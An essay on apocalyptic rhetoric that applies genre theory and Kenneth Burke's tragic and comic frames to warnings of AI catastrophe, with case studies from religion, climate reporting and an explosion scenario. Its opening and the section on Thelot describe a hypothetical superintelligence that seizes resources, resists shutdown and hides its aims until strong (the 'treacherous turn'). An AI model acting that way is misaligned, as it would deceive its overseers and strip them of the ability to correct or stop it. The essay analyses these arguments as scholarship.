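# Apocalyptic Rhetoric and the Argument over AI Catastrophe

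## What makes an argument apocalyptic?

The argument that AI could end in catastrophe begins with companies building AI systems that become more capable every year. If they continue, they may one day build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, because resources help with almost any goal and a shutdown defeats almost any goal. If it were much cleverer than the people who opposed it, it would probably succeed. Humanity would lose control of its future and might die out, either because the system killed people to remove a threat or because it used what they need to live for other purposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out a version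 of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a more pessimistic one.

People who reject the argument about AI catastrophe often call it apocalyptic, usually as a criticism. Scholars of communication use the word more neutrally for a type of argument, usually a story, in which history moves toward a catastrophic end that an authority claims to foresee. A warning of this type can still be true. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy takes seriously the objection that people have always forecast doom, but only "to some degree".

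### Disaster and unveiling

In ordinary English, an apocalypse is a very large disaster. The word comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, an unveiling, and in its older sense it means the disclosure of something hidden, above all God's plan for the end of the world. In *Visions of the End*, a short history of Christian expectations about the last days, Kyle (1997) calls the everyday meaning "only a half-truth" because in the religious tradition a triumph of good follows the destruction. A novel about a plague can be apocalyptic in the everyday sense without revealing anything hidden. The older sense applies to a preacher who explains this week's headlines as steps in an ancient plan, even if no disaster has happened yet.

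The rhetoric scholar Barry Brummett built his account on the older sense. *Premillennial Apocalyptic as a Rhetorical Genre* (1984) treats as a distinct genre the preaching of premillennialists, Christians who expect Christ to return before a thousand-year golden age. His book *Contemporary Apocalyptic Rhetoric* (1991) widened the account. Estabrooks (2016), in *The African American Apocalyptic as Prophetic Social Protest*, quotes his definition, in which apocalyptic discourse restores order by showing the present to be a pivotal moment, when history is about to "reveal and fulfill the underlying order and purpose in history". On Brummett's account, people turn to this discourse when their usual explanations can't account for an upheaval, and the speaker offers them a better explanation, in which events that looked like chaos were following a plan all along.

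Kyle agrees that disruption does not usually produce visions of the end unless it also seems inexplicable. He doubts that such visions are especially common among the poor. The Millerites, an American movement of the 1840s, were generally middle class. He thinks no single theory covers every period.

The folklorist Daniel Wojcik puts more weight on fate. His *Avertive Apocalypticism* (2011) defines fatalism as the belief that events are "inevitable, unalterable, and determined by external forces beyond human control". Dispensationalism, the most popular form of prophecy among evangelical Christians, is a clear case. Dispensationalists believe that nobody can prevent the destruction of the world, and they often regard trying to prevent it, including through peace work in the Middle East, as heresy. Estabrooks reports that Brummett came to a similar view, that the apocalyptic speaker asks people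 to change themselves to be ready for the end rather than to change history.

That definition is probably too narrow, and it would exclude most AI catastrophe warnings, since the people who issue them usually want governments or companies to act. Estabrooks objects that the existing scholarship is based on white fundamentalist Christians. In the speeches and writings of David Walker, Malcolm X and the Black Panther Party, the prediction that a corrupt order will fall often goes together with a call to resist it. In his *Appeal* of 1829, Walker warns that God or a slave revolt will destroy white Americans' nation unless they repent and abolish slavery.

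Wojcik also describes a conditional kind, avertive apocalypticism, which holds that destruction is near but people can still prevent it. Veronica Lueken, a visionary in New York, announced that a comet, a third world war and other disasters would kill three-quarters of mankind unless people prayed, did penance and returned to traditional Catholicism. Wojcik also discusses secular warnings, including Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), on nuclear war, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides. Schell and Carson described catastrophe to get people to prevent it, and Wojcik does not count them as fatalists.

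An AI catastrophe warning that ends by demanding a treaty resembles Schell's book, while one that ends by declaring the cause lost is closer to the Dispensationalists. Critics can describe this difference using Kenneth Burke's tragic and comic frames, which the rhetoric scholar Stephen O'Leary brought to the study of apocalypse.

### Four features to look for

Texts therefore vary in how much room they leave for human choice. The rest of what these scholars describe can be grouped into roughly four features, each of which a critic can look for in a text.

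- A story that moves one way. Kyle contrasts the circular history of most Eastern religions and ancient cultures with the straight line that the Hebrews and their neighbors drew. A circle has no last event.
- A catastrophic end, at which the present order stops altogether. Paradise may or may not follow. Wojcik (1997), in *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era*, finds that secular visions of doom usually leave redemption out and offer pessimism and absurdity in its place.
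- A force beyond ordinary control. Rayner, in *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe*, names gods, ancestors and nature. Wojcik's nuclear chapter adds a machine: the button that many Americans imagined on the President's desk, after which nobody could stop anything.
- A reader of signs, who claims to see where events are leading while other people miss it. This reader need not be religious. A San Francisco group named DOOM: The Society for Secular Armageddonism ran a telephone hotline on which a recorded message listed acid rain, AIDS, toxic waste and much else as "harbingers of destruction". According to Wojcik, the society received more than ten thousand calls between September and December of a single year.

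Ordinary believers differ on some of the same points. The UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse Now* describes a survey of 1,409 Americans, about a third of whom expected the world to end in their lifetime. They disagreed about who controls the end and what comes after it, so knowing that someone expects an apocalypse doesn't help much in predicting what they think anyone should do.

None of these scholars applied such a list to the AI catastrophe argument, so the following application of their ideas is open to dispute. The argument plainly includes the catastrophic end. It also includes the force, which is a superintelligence that its makers cannot stop and, in many tellings, a race among companies that no single company feels able to leave. The one-way story is present in a weaker form, because the argument starts from what happens if the companies carry on, and they might not.

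The argument for AI catastrophe doesn't clearly involve a reader of signs. Anyone may inspect and reject its premises, and it would be just as good if a stranger had made it. A speaker becomes a reader of signs by treating each new model or accident as confirmation of where things are heading, and asking the audience to trust their skill at interpreting these events. Two people can therefore make the same argument when only one of them is speaking apocalyptically.

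A plain risk estimate lacks all four features. Suppose an engineer reports that a dam's gate has a 5% chance of failure next year. The estimate covers one year much like any other, and failure would harm only the valley. The cause is a worn hinge, which a crew can replace, and any engineer with the maintenance records can repeat the calculation. Suppose instead that a speaker tells the town that the gate has been giving way ever since people forgot the river, that the leaks are there for those with eyes to see, and that the valley will soon be gone. The gate's chance of failure may still be 5%.

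A text that includes a number can still be apocalyptic, though. In *Apocalyptic Argument and the Anticipation of Catastrophe*, O'Leary (1997) applied the model he had developed for religious discourse, with its three standard themes of evil, time and authority, to the debate over an earthquake prediction for New Madrid, Missouri. The prediction caused a panic in the American Midwest in December 1990. O'Leary thought the model fitted the debate, even though an earthquake forecast sounds like a matter for seismologists.

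In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates of how likely various risks are to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests in response that implicit religious narratives may have led him to overemphasize AI relative to climate change.

### Resemblance and influence

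That reply is about where Ord's estimate came from, and such claims are much easier to make than to support. Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, the first chapter of his book *Apocalypse without God*, describes the inference usually behind them. If a religious apocalyptic tradition influenced a text, the text will contain images like those in the tradition. The text does contain such images, so the tradition must have influenced it. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Jones points out that rain will wet a neighbor's driveway, but a sprinkler will too. Similarly, people who have never read the Book of Revelation also fear catastrophe, and a writer can take images of ruin from histories of war.

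Jones's best example is the speech in which President George W. Bush announced military strikes in Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11. Bush said that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". The scholars Bruce Lincoln and Alison McQueen heard an allusion to a passage in Revelation where the powerful hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones prefers the more ordinary explanation that the Taliban hid in caves. He accepts that Bush may have had Revelation in mind, but says nobody has shown it.

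Scholars made similar complaints in the 1960s. The political theorist Judith Shklar argued that looking for continuities between religious sects and modern ideologies blurred important distinctions, and the philosopher Hans Blumenberg added that the comparison was often used as an attack. Calling a modern idea a religious one in disguise suggests that it isn't legitimate in its own right.

Jones proposes that scholars keep studying the subject but limit claims of influence to secular thinkers who openly mention religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts. Friedrich Engels did so when he praised Thomas Müntzer, an apocalyptic preacher of the Reformation. Jones accepts that this rule will miss people who borrowed without saying so. In those cases, he argues, scholars may note the likeness but cannot know what caused it.

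Rhetorical critics have a partial defence, because Brummett's genre concerns how a text works on an audience, and a critic can examine that without knowing what its author had read. A critic can find all four features in a warning of AI catastrophe without concluding anything about the Bible's influence on it. But Jones would not even call the warning apocalyptic without strong evidence of influence, because the word suggests that a belief is bizarre and irrational, whether or not the scholar intends that. A careful definition does not fully address this concern, since most people who hear a warning called apocalyptic will not have read the definition.

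### What writers have said about AI

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the US-based Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) largely ignores such cautions. Thelot lists six stages that appear in most millenarian stories (those in which a violent upheaval leads to a perfect age) and finds a counterpart for each in talk about AI.

| Stage | In millenarian stories | In talk about AI, according to Thelot |
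|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People are disillusioned with a bad and imperfect world | Human bodies and human intelligence are flawed |
| Prophecy | A warning of a cataclysm or a coming urges listeners to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies and usher in superintelligence |
| Tribulation | Famine, war or collapse usually leaves only the worthy | People lose their jobs and AI upends society |
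| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | A superintelligence that does not share human values could end humanity |
| Divine or supernatural intervention | A god steps in or, in secular versions, a breakthrough arrives | Only the AI researcher can solve the alignment problem, that of giving AI the right goals |
| Utopia | An era of peace and justice begins | Abundance, life on other planets and a digital existence without end |

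The right-hand column combines the views of two groups who disagree. The flawed body and the digital paradise come from enthusiasts such as the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, while the danger of extinction comes from people who warn about AI. There is some basis for combining them, because some of those who warn do hope for a splendid future if the alignment problem is solvable. But Thelot also describes the cataclysm as inevitable and necessary for paradise to arrive, and a person who wants to stop companies from building superintelligence doesn't believe it is either.

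Thelot is also imprecise about the argument itself. The essay conflates the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and shows its real aims once it is strong, with instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The treacherous turn is a form of deception, while instrumental convergence is the step that is supposed to make loss of control likely even when nobody gave the system a harmful goal. A reader who misses that step will think the argument is more like a fable than it is.

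The conclusion is the weakest part of Thelot's essay. From the warnings' likeness to older prophecies, Thelot infers that they are of less concern for policy and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The likeness doesn't show that an ancient fear prompted the warnings, and even if one did, officials would still need to know whether the systems are dangerous. Thelot makes a better criticism, which doesn't depend on the likeness, when asking who gets into the promised paradise. The essay notes that the best-known visionaries of AI are overwhelmingly Western and male, and that the future they describe may suit people like themselves.

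Others made the comparison earlier. Thelot draws on the religion scholar Robert Geraci, whose 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" dealt with the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, the sociologist James Hughes sorts both utopian and apocalyptic talk about new technologies by the older millennial types they resemble. He argues that each type has its own bias, toward overrating a danger, underrating it, or being fatalistic about it, and that people who know these biases can better separate a grounded assessment from its cultural baggage. Hughes's approach seems more useful because he treats the resemblance as a reason to check an estimate, not as a substitute for one.

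Scholars of rhetoric in the strict sense appear to have written very little about the argument that AI could kill everyone. There seems to be no peer-reviewed study that applies Burke's frames or O'Leary's three themes to it, though one may exist. Anyone studying how such warnings work has to use methods that critics developed for the rhetoric of preachers and for rhetoric about nuclear war and the climate, and some of these methods may not fit.

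## What did Kenneth Burke mean by tragic and comic frames?

Kenneth Burke (1897–1993) was an American critic who first wrote about poetry, fiction and music and became one of the main influences on the modern study of rhetoric. He described the tragic and comic frames in *Attitudes Toward History* (1937), which many readers have found very hard to follow. An early reviewer compared it to a tropical jungle. Keith Gibson, who repeats the remark in KB Journal (2006), blames some of the difficulty on lost context. Burke's first readers knew James Frazer's *The Golden Bough*, a huge study of magic and ritual, and Gibson argues they would have recognized its plan in Burke's book. Frazer began with the priest of a grove at Nemi, in Italy, who kept his office until a stronger man killed him. Burke was also interested in how communities renew themselves by killing someone, though he wanted them to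 find another way.

### Frames of acceptance and rejection

Burke used "frame of acceptance" to mean a "more or less organized system of meanings" (quoted in Crable, 2020, *Beat the Devil, Beat the Devil, Beat the Devil, Beat the...*) that a person uses to size up a historical situation and take a role in it. For example, a farmer who sees a drought as a test from God will pray, and one who sees it as bad luck will buy insurance. Someone can accept a situation in this sense and still dislike it. A frame of rejection emphasizes refusing some authority, such as a king or an employer. Burke considered rejection a by-product of acceptance, because people who refuse one authority usually do so out of loyalty to another.

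Burke named the frames after literary forms. Epic, tragedy and comedy mostly help people come to terms with their situation, while satire and burlesque mostly help them reject it. Tragedy and comedy are both warnings against pride. In a tragedy, pride is a crime, and gods or fate make the hero suffer for it. Pride in a comedy makes people stupid, and because no god steps in, the characters have to find their own way out of the mess they made.

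Burke preferred the comic frame. He wrote that enlightenment can go no further than picturing people "not as vicious, but as mistaken", and he included himself. He thought every insight brings its own kind of blindness, so the person telling the story must be wrong about something too. A writer who merely calls his opponents fools therefore hasn't written a comedy in Burke's sense.

Burke preferred comedy partly because it takes more explaining. A comic writer can't attribute events to fate or wickedness, so he has to show how fairly reasonable people came to act as they did. Burke also thought comedy was better at winning people over. In 1935, he advised a congress of left-wing writers in New York to stop addressing "the worker" and speak of "the people", a term Americans already used for themselves. His communist colleagues criticized him so harshly that he regretted the speech, but he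 kept the idea and argued in *Attitudes Toward History* that propaganda needs a charitable attitude toward those it hopes to convert. He also hoped that people who saw themselves as characters in a comedy could observe themselves while they acted. Crable reports that Burke's large later project on human motives began as a theory of comedy.

### From guilt to the scapegoat

Burke's account of why people look for villains came mostly later, above all in *The Rhetoric of Religion* (1961). He starts from the idea that every social order forbids some acts and ranks some people above others. Nobody can keep all the rules or feel at ease with every rank, so an order always produces guilt. Burke used "guilt" for almost any uneasy feeling, including anxiety, embarrassment and disgust, and a person can feel it without having done anything wrong.

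Burke thought people had two main ways of getting rid of guilt. They can punish themselves, for example by fasting, confessing or resigning, which he called mortification. Or they can put the guilt on someone else and then punish or expel that person, which he called scapegoating, or victimage. Afterwards the group feels clean again, which he called redemption. But the restored order also has rules and ranks, which create new guilt, so the cycle starts over.

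Scapegoating takes three steps in Burke's *A Grammar of Motives* (1945). At first, the group and the victim share the fault. Next, the group separates itself from the victim and treats the fault as the victim's alone. Finally, the group feels united by its opposition to the victim. Burke had already studied an extreme case in a 1939 essay on *Mein Kampf*, where he argued that Hitler offered quarrelling Germans this kind of unity by making the Jews their common enemy. A scapegoat may be wholly innocent, as the Jews were, or partly to blame. Someone becomes a scapegoat when others use that person's punishment to get rid of their own share of the fault.

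The relief can be real even if the victim had nothing to do with the trouble. People in a town may feel so much better after punishing somebody that they stop looking for the cause.

The tragedy Burke described in 1937 and the cycle he worked out later are separate ideas, but critics have since combined them. "Tragic frame" now usually means an account in which the outcome was fated and someone has to be punished for the guilt.

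### One explosion told four ways

Suppose a tank explodes at a paint factory and kills three people. The night foreman had switched off an alarm that had sounded falsely forty times that month. The managers had twice postponed replacing a faulty valve, and an inspector had signed a form without visiting.

In a tragic version, the fire became inevitable the day the founder boasted that the factory could never burn. The foreman silenced the alarm, so he must answer for it. The company dismisses him and a court sends him to prison. The mayor tells a memorial service that the town can now begin to heal, and the factory reopens with the same kind of alarm.

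A comic teller would want to know why switching off the alarm seemed sensible at one in the morning. After forty false alarms, the foreman assumed this was another. The managers thought a second valve would work if the first one stuck. The inspector had sixty other factories to visit. The neighbors, one of whom may be telling the story, had complained about the noise of the siren. Each could have done something differently, and the story, which need not be funny, ends with the town arguing about a better alarm and a second inspector.

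The burlesque is easier to write. The teller makes the foreman a dolt who sleeps through the siren, and omits the forty false alarms because an audience that knew about them might sympathize with him. An industry can ridicule its critics in the same way, by omitting facts that might win them sympathy.

In the melodrama, the owners knew about the valve and left it alone because replacing it would have meant losing a day's production. The dead workers are their victims, and the heroine is a widow who refuses the company's settlement. The foreman hardly appears. Anyone who hears the story has to side with the widow or with the owners.

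The tragedy and the melodrama are easy to confuse because both blame somebody. In the tragedy, however, the explosion was bound to happen, and punishing the guilty man settles the matter. In the melodrama, the owners could have prevented it, and the fight with them continues. The comedy and the burlesque are both about foolishness, but only the comic teller explains the fool's reasons and admits to being a bit of a fool too.

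A storyteller choosing among these versions has to consider what the managers knew, as well as taste. The melodrama is unfair to them if they really believed the second valve would work, while the comic version is too lenient if they had read a report saying it would fail and hidden it.

### Perfection and technology

Burke ends his best-known definition of human beings, in *Language as Symbolic Action* (1966), by calling them "rotten with perfection". He adapted Aristotle's idea of entelechy, that a thing develops toward an end that belongs to its nature, as an acorn develops into an oak. Burke applied it to words. Once people adopt a set of terms, they feel tempted to follow them to their most complete conclusion, whether or not it is good for them.

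Jodie Nicotra illustrates this in a keynote address printed in KB Journal (2017), using an essay by the humorist David Sedaris about his Fitbit, a step counter. Sedaris went from twelve thousand steps a day to twenty-five thousand, and eventually to sixty thousand. He expected to stop only when his feet snapped off. Concern for his health would have been a reason to stop much earlier, but he was following a step count, which can always go up.

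A speaker can also make an enemy "perfect" by describing an opponent in worse and worse terms until he has no excuse and no good quality left. Burke's example was again the Nazi portrayal of Jews. The love of perfection helps explain how a group can turn a person with ordinary faults, or none that matter, into a scapegoat.

Burke considered technology the largest case. In *Kenneth Burke*, Coupe quotes a remark from *Attitudes Toward History* about a "little fellow named Ecology", who teaches that people who exploit the planet must eventually suffer if they disturb its balance too much. Over the next few decades, Burke's concern grew into dread. He compulsively took notes on pollution and wished he could stop. He was hardly more cheerful about nuclear war. He thought that if people avoided it, this would be mainly because makeshift political measures happened to get in one another's way.

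In *On Human Nature*, a collection of his late essays, Burke describes technology as "a self-perpetuating cycle quite beyond our ability to adopt any major reforms". William Rueckert, who edited the collection, explains that Burke regarded technology as the perfection of reason and thought reason could be suicidal. Hill, in *"The Human Barnyard" and Kenneth Burke's Philosophy of Technology*, sets out to correct the impression such views might give that Burke hated machines. He begins, though, with a 1946 letter in which Burke's friend Malcolm Cowley praises his own new garden tractor and says he can't imagine Burke buying one.

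Burke's remedy was satire. In "Towards Helhaven" (1971), he stopped lamenting pollution and recommended more of it. If people have polluted a lake, he proposed, they should pollute it ten times as much, in case the result turns out to be a new source of energy or a useful poison. The fortunate few can escape to a bubble on the Moon. The same essay describes a plan in which a computer predicts the career of every two-year-old. If the predictions show, say, that the country will have too many accountants, the state chooses the surplus ones by lot and gives them, at the proper ages, the grades, diplomas and wages they would have earned.

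Nicotra calls this attitude comic ambivalence, meaning that Burke expected the worst and treated the expectation partly as a joke. Readers could miss the humor. In 1930 he had published a satire in praise of waste, which called arms production an especially efficient way to waste things. A syndicated columnist took the article literally and denounced it in newspapers across the country.

A more serious difficulty is that Burke's view of technology doesn't fit his own comic frame very well. Comedy is supposed to do without fate, yet he asked readers to think of technology as a kind of destiny, which by his own definitions is closer to tragedy. The satire brings back some of the comedy, because the people racing toward ruin in it are foolish and Burke counts himself among them. But Nicotra observes that the satire is still a way of saying no to technology, which makes it a frame of rejection.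 She would rather begin by admitting the compulsion and treating it as an addiction, as environmentalists do when they describe the West as addicted to oil.

### What about wrongs that deserve outrage?

The rhetoric scholar Herbert Simons first made the best-known objection to the comic frame in the 1970s. He argued that if the people who do harm are only foolish, nobody has good grounds for outrage at them, and that without outrage it is hard to get anyone to act against a Hitler or a Stalin. According to Simons, Burke replied, "Bjeez! That guy's on to me."

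Burke did not always seem to mind the consequence. At a conference in Philadelphia in 1984, he told a story about a doctor who had charged him double. Burke was so angry that his blood pressure rose dangerously. He sat up all night writing out the doctor's tricks, and by dawn he understood the swindler and his blood pressure had come down. The story supports Simons's point, since Burke felt better but the doctor could presumably go on overcharging patients.

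Some of Burke's readers accept that the comic frame tends toward resignation. According to *George Meredith and the Comic Spirit in Kenneth Burke's Early Poetry*, Rueckert thought comedy helps people adapt to their circumstances and contemplate their need for order with "neo-stoic resignation". Thames, in *The Gordian Not*, makes a broader charge of quietism, or accepting things as they are. On his reading, Burke traced most of the world's problems to language, so no political action could cure them. A drama may relieve an audience's tensions, but it leaves the world outside the theater unchanged.

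The charge fits Burke's theory better than it fits his writing on public affairs. "Towards Helhaven" contains angry passages about the Vietnam War, which he called dishonorable, and about the women, children and old men whom the bombing killed. Simons knew that Burke often expressed outrage, but complained that Burke's method did not entitle him to it.

In a 1999 paper, Simons tried to repair the method by proposing that people start with their anger, examine themselves in the comic manner, and express whatever outrage is left. By 2009 he doubted this, partly because of an exchange with the scholar Gregory Desilet, who pointed out that the method depended entirely on how deeply people examined themselves. Almost anyone can claim to have done that deeply enough. Simons added that people don't have to rely on their own judgment. Airlines require crews to question the captain's decisions, and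 journals send articles to reviewers who don't know who wrote them.

His later objection is simpler, and I think no defender of the comic frame has a good answer to it, because people can be both vicious and mistaken.

The owners of the paint factory could have hidden a report about the valve and still believed that an explosion was unlikely. To tell a crime from an error, Simons looked for the signs a court would look for, such as premeditation, collusion and a cover-up. Desilet had likewise proposed the courtroom as a model, because a court hears both sides before judging. Given this objection, the comic frame is defensible only in a weaker form, as a good way to start an inquiry. Assuming that people are mistaken makes the inquirer look for their reasons, but the inquiry may still find that they knew what they were doing.

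Desilet and Appel (2011), in *Choosing a Rhetoric of the Enemy*, see a conflict in Burke between the comic attitude and what he called the "Iron Law of History", by which order leads to guilt and guilt to a victim. They offer a different solution, which is to make a scapegoat of scapegoating itself. A speaker can condemn the practice forcefully, and even support a war against those who engage in it, while keeping in mind his own side's faults and the need to live with the enemy afterwards. They find an example in Franklin Roosevelt's wartime speeches, which move from what they call "factional tragedy" to reconciliation.

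Their solution works well for a war against the Nazis, whose crimes depended on scapegoating. It is less helpful with the paint factory, where the wrong might be a hidden report and there is no scapegoat. It also postpones the comedy, because while the war lasts the public hears a lot about the enemy's guilt and has to trust that reconciliation will follow.

### Schwarze's defence of melodrama

Steven Schwarze, who studied environmental rhetoric, doubted that critics should prefer comedy, and in a 2006 essay he defended melodrama. *Environmental melodrama, coal, and the politics of sustainable energy* (Schwarze, Peeples and colleagues, 2014) lists the four features he gave melodrama. It concerns a social or political conflict, divides the parties sharply, treats the issue as a moral one, and encourages a single feeling toward each side. Schwarze called this last feature monopathy.

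His main case was Libby, Montana, a town with a long history of asbestos contamination. High Country News (2005) described one of the victims, Alice Priest, who was 76 and had been on oxygen day and night for three years. Schwarze (2003), in *Juxtaposition in Environmental Health Rhetoric*, argued that a stark contrast between right and wrong was morally appropriate and had helped expose the contamination despite scientific uncertainty and slow institutions.

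The argument for melodrama is strongest where talk of a common interest hides that some people profit from harm to others. A comic teller who asks everyone involved to admit their mistakes may protect the people who caused the harm. A melodramatic teller can divide the parties and so show that their interests were already opposed. A charitable telling is therefore not always better, though this does not show that melodrama is always fair.

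Schwarze and his colleagues also show problems with melodrama. They studied *The Last Mountain* (2011), a documentary about companies that blow the tops off mountains in West Virginia to reach coal. Its chief villains are President George W. Bush and Don Blankenship, the former head of the mining company Massey Energy. In 2009, one of Massey's mines had 500 health and safety violations and received a fine of $168,000, less than the company made in an hour. A methane explosion there killed 29 miners the following year. After telling this story, the filmmakers leave the screen black for a moment.

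Schwarze and his colleagues think the film works less well when it moves from the mines to energy and climate change. Other critics had already argued that melodrama suits such diffuse problems badly. Maria Gunnoe, an activist in the film, unintentionally shows why when she says of coal that "everybody's causing it". A viewer who uses electricity from coal can't simply side with the victims. Schwarze and his colleagues nevertheless think the film failed because its makers abandoned melodrama too early, and that they should have kept the political conflict in view when they turned to the climate.

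That may be right, but the study is a reading of the film and did not measure how audiences reacted. The claim that the moral contrast worked at Libby is also hard to test, because nobody can rerun the controversy with a gentler story. Schwarze's moral argument for melodrama is therefore better supported than his claim about its effects.

Edward Appel disagreed with this approach in a 2008 article, mainly over the name. Schwarze kept "tragedy" for conflicts within a person and used "melodrama" for conflicts between groups. Appel wanted to keep "tragic frame" for the most virulent and victimizing kinds of persuasion. Either usage can work if the critic defines it, but using one label for both kinds of story loses a useful distinction. The campaigners at Libby accused people of causing a harm that was still going on and wanted it dealt with, whereas Hitler blamed the Jews for troubles they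 had not caused, and his story ended with them gone. The word "tragic" is also useful for stories in which fate matters more than any villain, and O'Leary kept it when he extended Burke's frames to predictions of the end of the world.

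## Are warnings of AI catastrophe tragic or comic?

O'Leary distinguished tragic from comic apocalypse in a 1993 article and developed the distinction a year later in his book *Arguing the Apocalypse*. He added to Burke's contrast between guilt and error by arguing that the two kinds of story also treat time differently. In a comic apocalypse, time is "open-ended", so people can still change what happens. In a tragic one, fate has already decided what happens, and the story leads to a date or horizon "beyond which human choice is superfluous".

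The difference is easiest to see in how believers handle dates. William Miller, the farmer and preacher who led the Millerites, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. People who accepted his sums could repent and warn their neighbors, but they couldn't change the date. O'Leary contrasts such readings with Augustine's. The fifth-century bishop also believed in a last judgment, but he took the thousand years in Revelation to be the age of the Church, which had already begun and might last any length of time. He told a fellow bishop that nobody could work out when it would end. An apocalypse can therefore be comic in O'Leary's sense even if the end is certain, so long as its date is unknown and what people do before then still matters.

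O'Leary thought apocalyptic talk was ambivalent and that even a ruinous scenario might move people to act. A critic therefore needs a way to judge how far a particular text presents the future as open.

### Global warming in the American press

In 2009 the communication scholars Christina Foust and William Murphy looked for both kinds of apocalypse in American news about global warming. They searched a database for articles from 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, to 2007. Each article had to include "global warming" or "climate change" in its headline or opening paragraphs, and "catastrophe" anywhere in the text. They found 105 articles: 55 in the New York Times, 32 in the Washington Post, 10 in Time magazine or its subsidiaries and 8 in USA Today. They read these closely to see how writers portrayed people as able or unable to affect the outcome.

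Verb choice mattered a great deal. A reporter who writes that warming *could* flood a coast leaves more room for people to prevent the flood or adapt to it than one who writes that it *will*, or who uses the present tense as if the flood had begun. Foust and Murphy give the example of the chemist James Lovelock, who told the New York Times that after a rise of 14 degrees most life "will have to move up to the Arctic basin".

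Many articles mixed the verbs, and some combined them in what Foust and Murphy call an "if-will/would" construction. According to one article, Greenland's ice sheet will probably begin to melt uncontrollably if global temperatures rise by more than 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit, and a rapid meltdown would flood coastal cities and farms. The "if" offers some hope that people can act, but these articles present the consequences as settled once the condition is met.

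Foust and Murphy also looked at how fast the story moves. They criticized the columnist Bob Herbert for writing in 2000 that the fastest warming in the history of civilization was "already under way", because readers may conclude that it is too late to act. An article about the sea rising one meter over 93 years leaves more time in which readers can imagine doing something.

Some warnings describe a total ending and others a partial one. A writer who compares today's warming with a mass extinction 250 million years ago, or with the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, invites readers to imagine the worst ending for themselves. Another writer described a partial ending, telling New Yorkers that they could manage an extra 5 to 10 inches of water over the next few decades.

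The last marker is what drives events. The most tragic passages concern feedback loops, as when melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more heat and melts more ice. In these passages, people can only watch once the loop has started. Foust and Murphy point out that a story about an unstoppable natural force shifts blame away from the people who burned the fuel. In comic articles, human decisions can still change the outcome. The climate scientist Gerald Meehl told a reporter that a sharp cut in emissions could prevent catastrophe and that "it does make a difference what we do". The comic version is still apocalyptic, because people have only a few choices, and some of those are ways of adapting to losses they can no longer prevent.

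Foust and Murphy recommend the comic version and give three pieces of advice. Speakers should connect warming to something listeners already care about, such as independence from foreign oil. They should give a realistic sense of time and avoid ultimatums such as acting within ten years or facing an apocalypse. They should start the story with what people do, rather than with a mysterious rise in carbon dioxide, so that the people who made the mistake appear able to correct it. Foust and Murphy think changing light bulbs is a fine start if it leads to collective action and larger reforms.

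The study has serious limits. Searching for "catastrophe" turns up apocalyptic articles but is a poor way to learn how common they are. Foust and Murphy admit that the term may have brought in views from outside the mainstream, and they leave everyday reporting to other researchers. They also didn't measure how readers responded to the articles, and only experiments could show whether a tragic text makes readers give up. They call the tragic frame ineffective partly because the United States did very little about emissions during the decade they studied, but the cost of cutting emissions or lobbying by oil companies could explain that equally well.

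Some of their readings are also strained. They complain that a 1997 article gave readers no sense of the time scale, although it had just estimated the warming by 2100. They treat a reporter's statement that open water "absorbs heat from the sun" as a sign of fatalism, but it is a physical fact. The right verb depends partly on the facts, and a writer who always uses "could" to sound hopeful will sometimes be wrong.

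### A checklist and four warnings

With that caution, the markers make a short checklist.

| Question | Tragic answer | Comic answer |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is the outcome? | It is happening or will happen | It could happen |
| How much time is left? | Almost none | Enough to change course |
| How complete is the ending? | Everything ends for everyone | Some people and places lose more than others, and life goes on |
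| What drives events? | A force beyond human control | Human decisions |

If the outcome depends on an "if", a critic also has to ask whether anyone can still do something about the condition.

The readings below are a new application of these markers, and another reader might score the texts differently. The four warnings chosen make a reasonable test because their writers want quite different things.

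The earliest is an article that Yudkowsky published in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide halt. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it.

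One of the signatories was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. More than three years later, he urged his industry to slow down without stopping in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The remaining text is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the problem for over two decades.

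### "If anyone builds it"

The book's title is an if-will sentence of the kind Foust and Murphy describe. People can still act to prevent the condition, but the consequence is fixed if it is met.

The condition leaves more room for human choice than the one in the Greenland article. People affect the world's temperature through billions of decisions over decades, and by the time it passes a threshold, they may be unable to bring it back down. A fairly small number of companies would build a superintelligence deliberately, using expensive equipment, and governments could forbid it.

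The consequence leaves less room for other outcomes. "Everyone dies" is in the present tense, which English speakers use for regularities, as in "if you heat ice, it melts", so the deaths sound like the result of a law of nature. The title has no "probably" and leaves no time between the building and the deaths for a rescue.

The word "anyone" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies that a careful company or a democratic government would fare no better than a reckless one, which removes the usual reason for racing to build it first. It also means that the title has no villain. But it makes catastrophe harder to escape, because a single builder is enough to kill everybody and survival therefore requires every possible builder to hold back.

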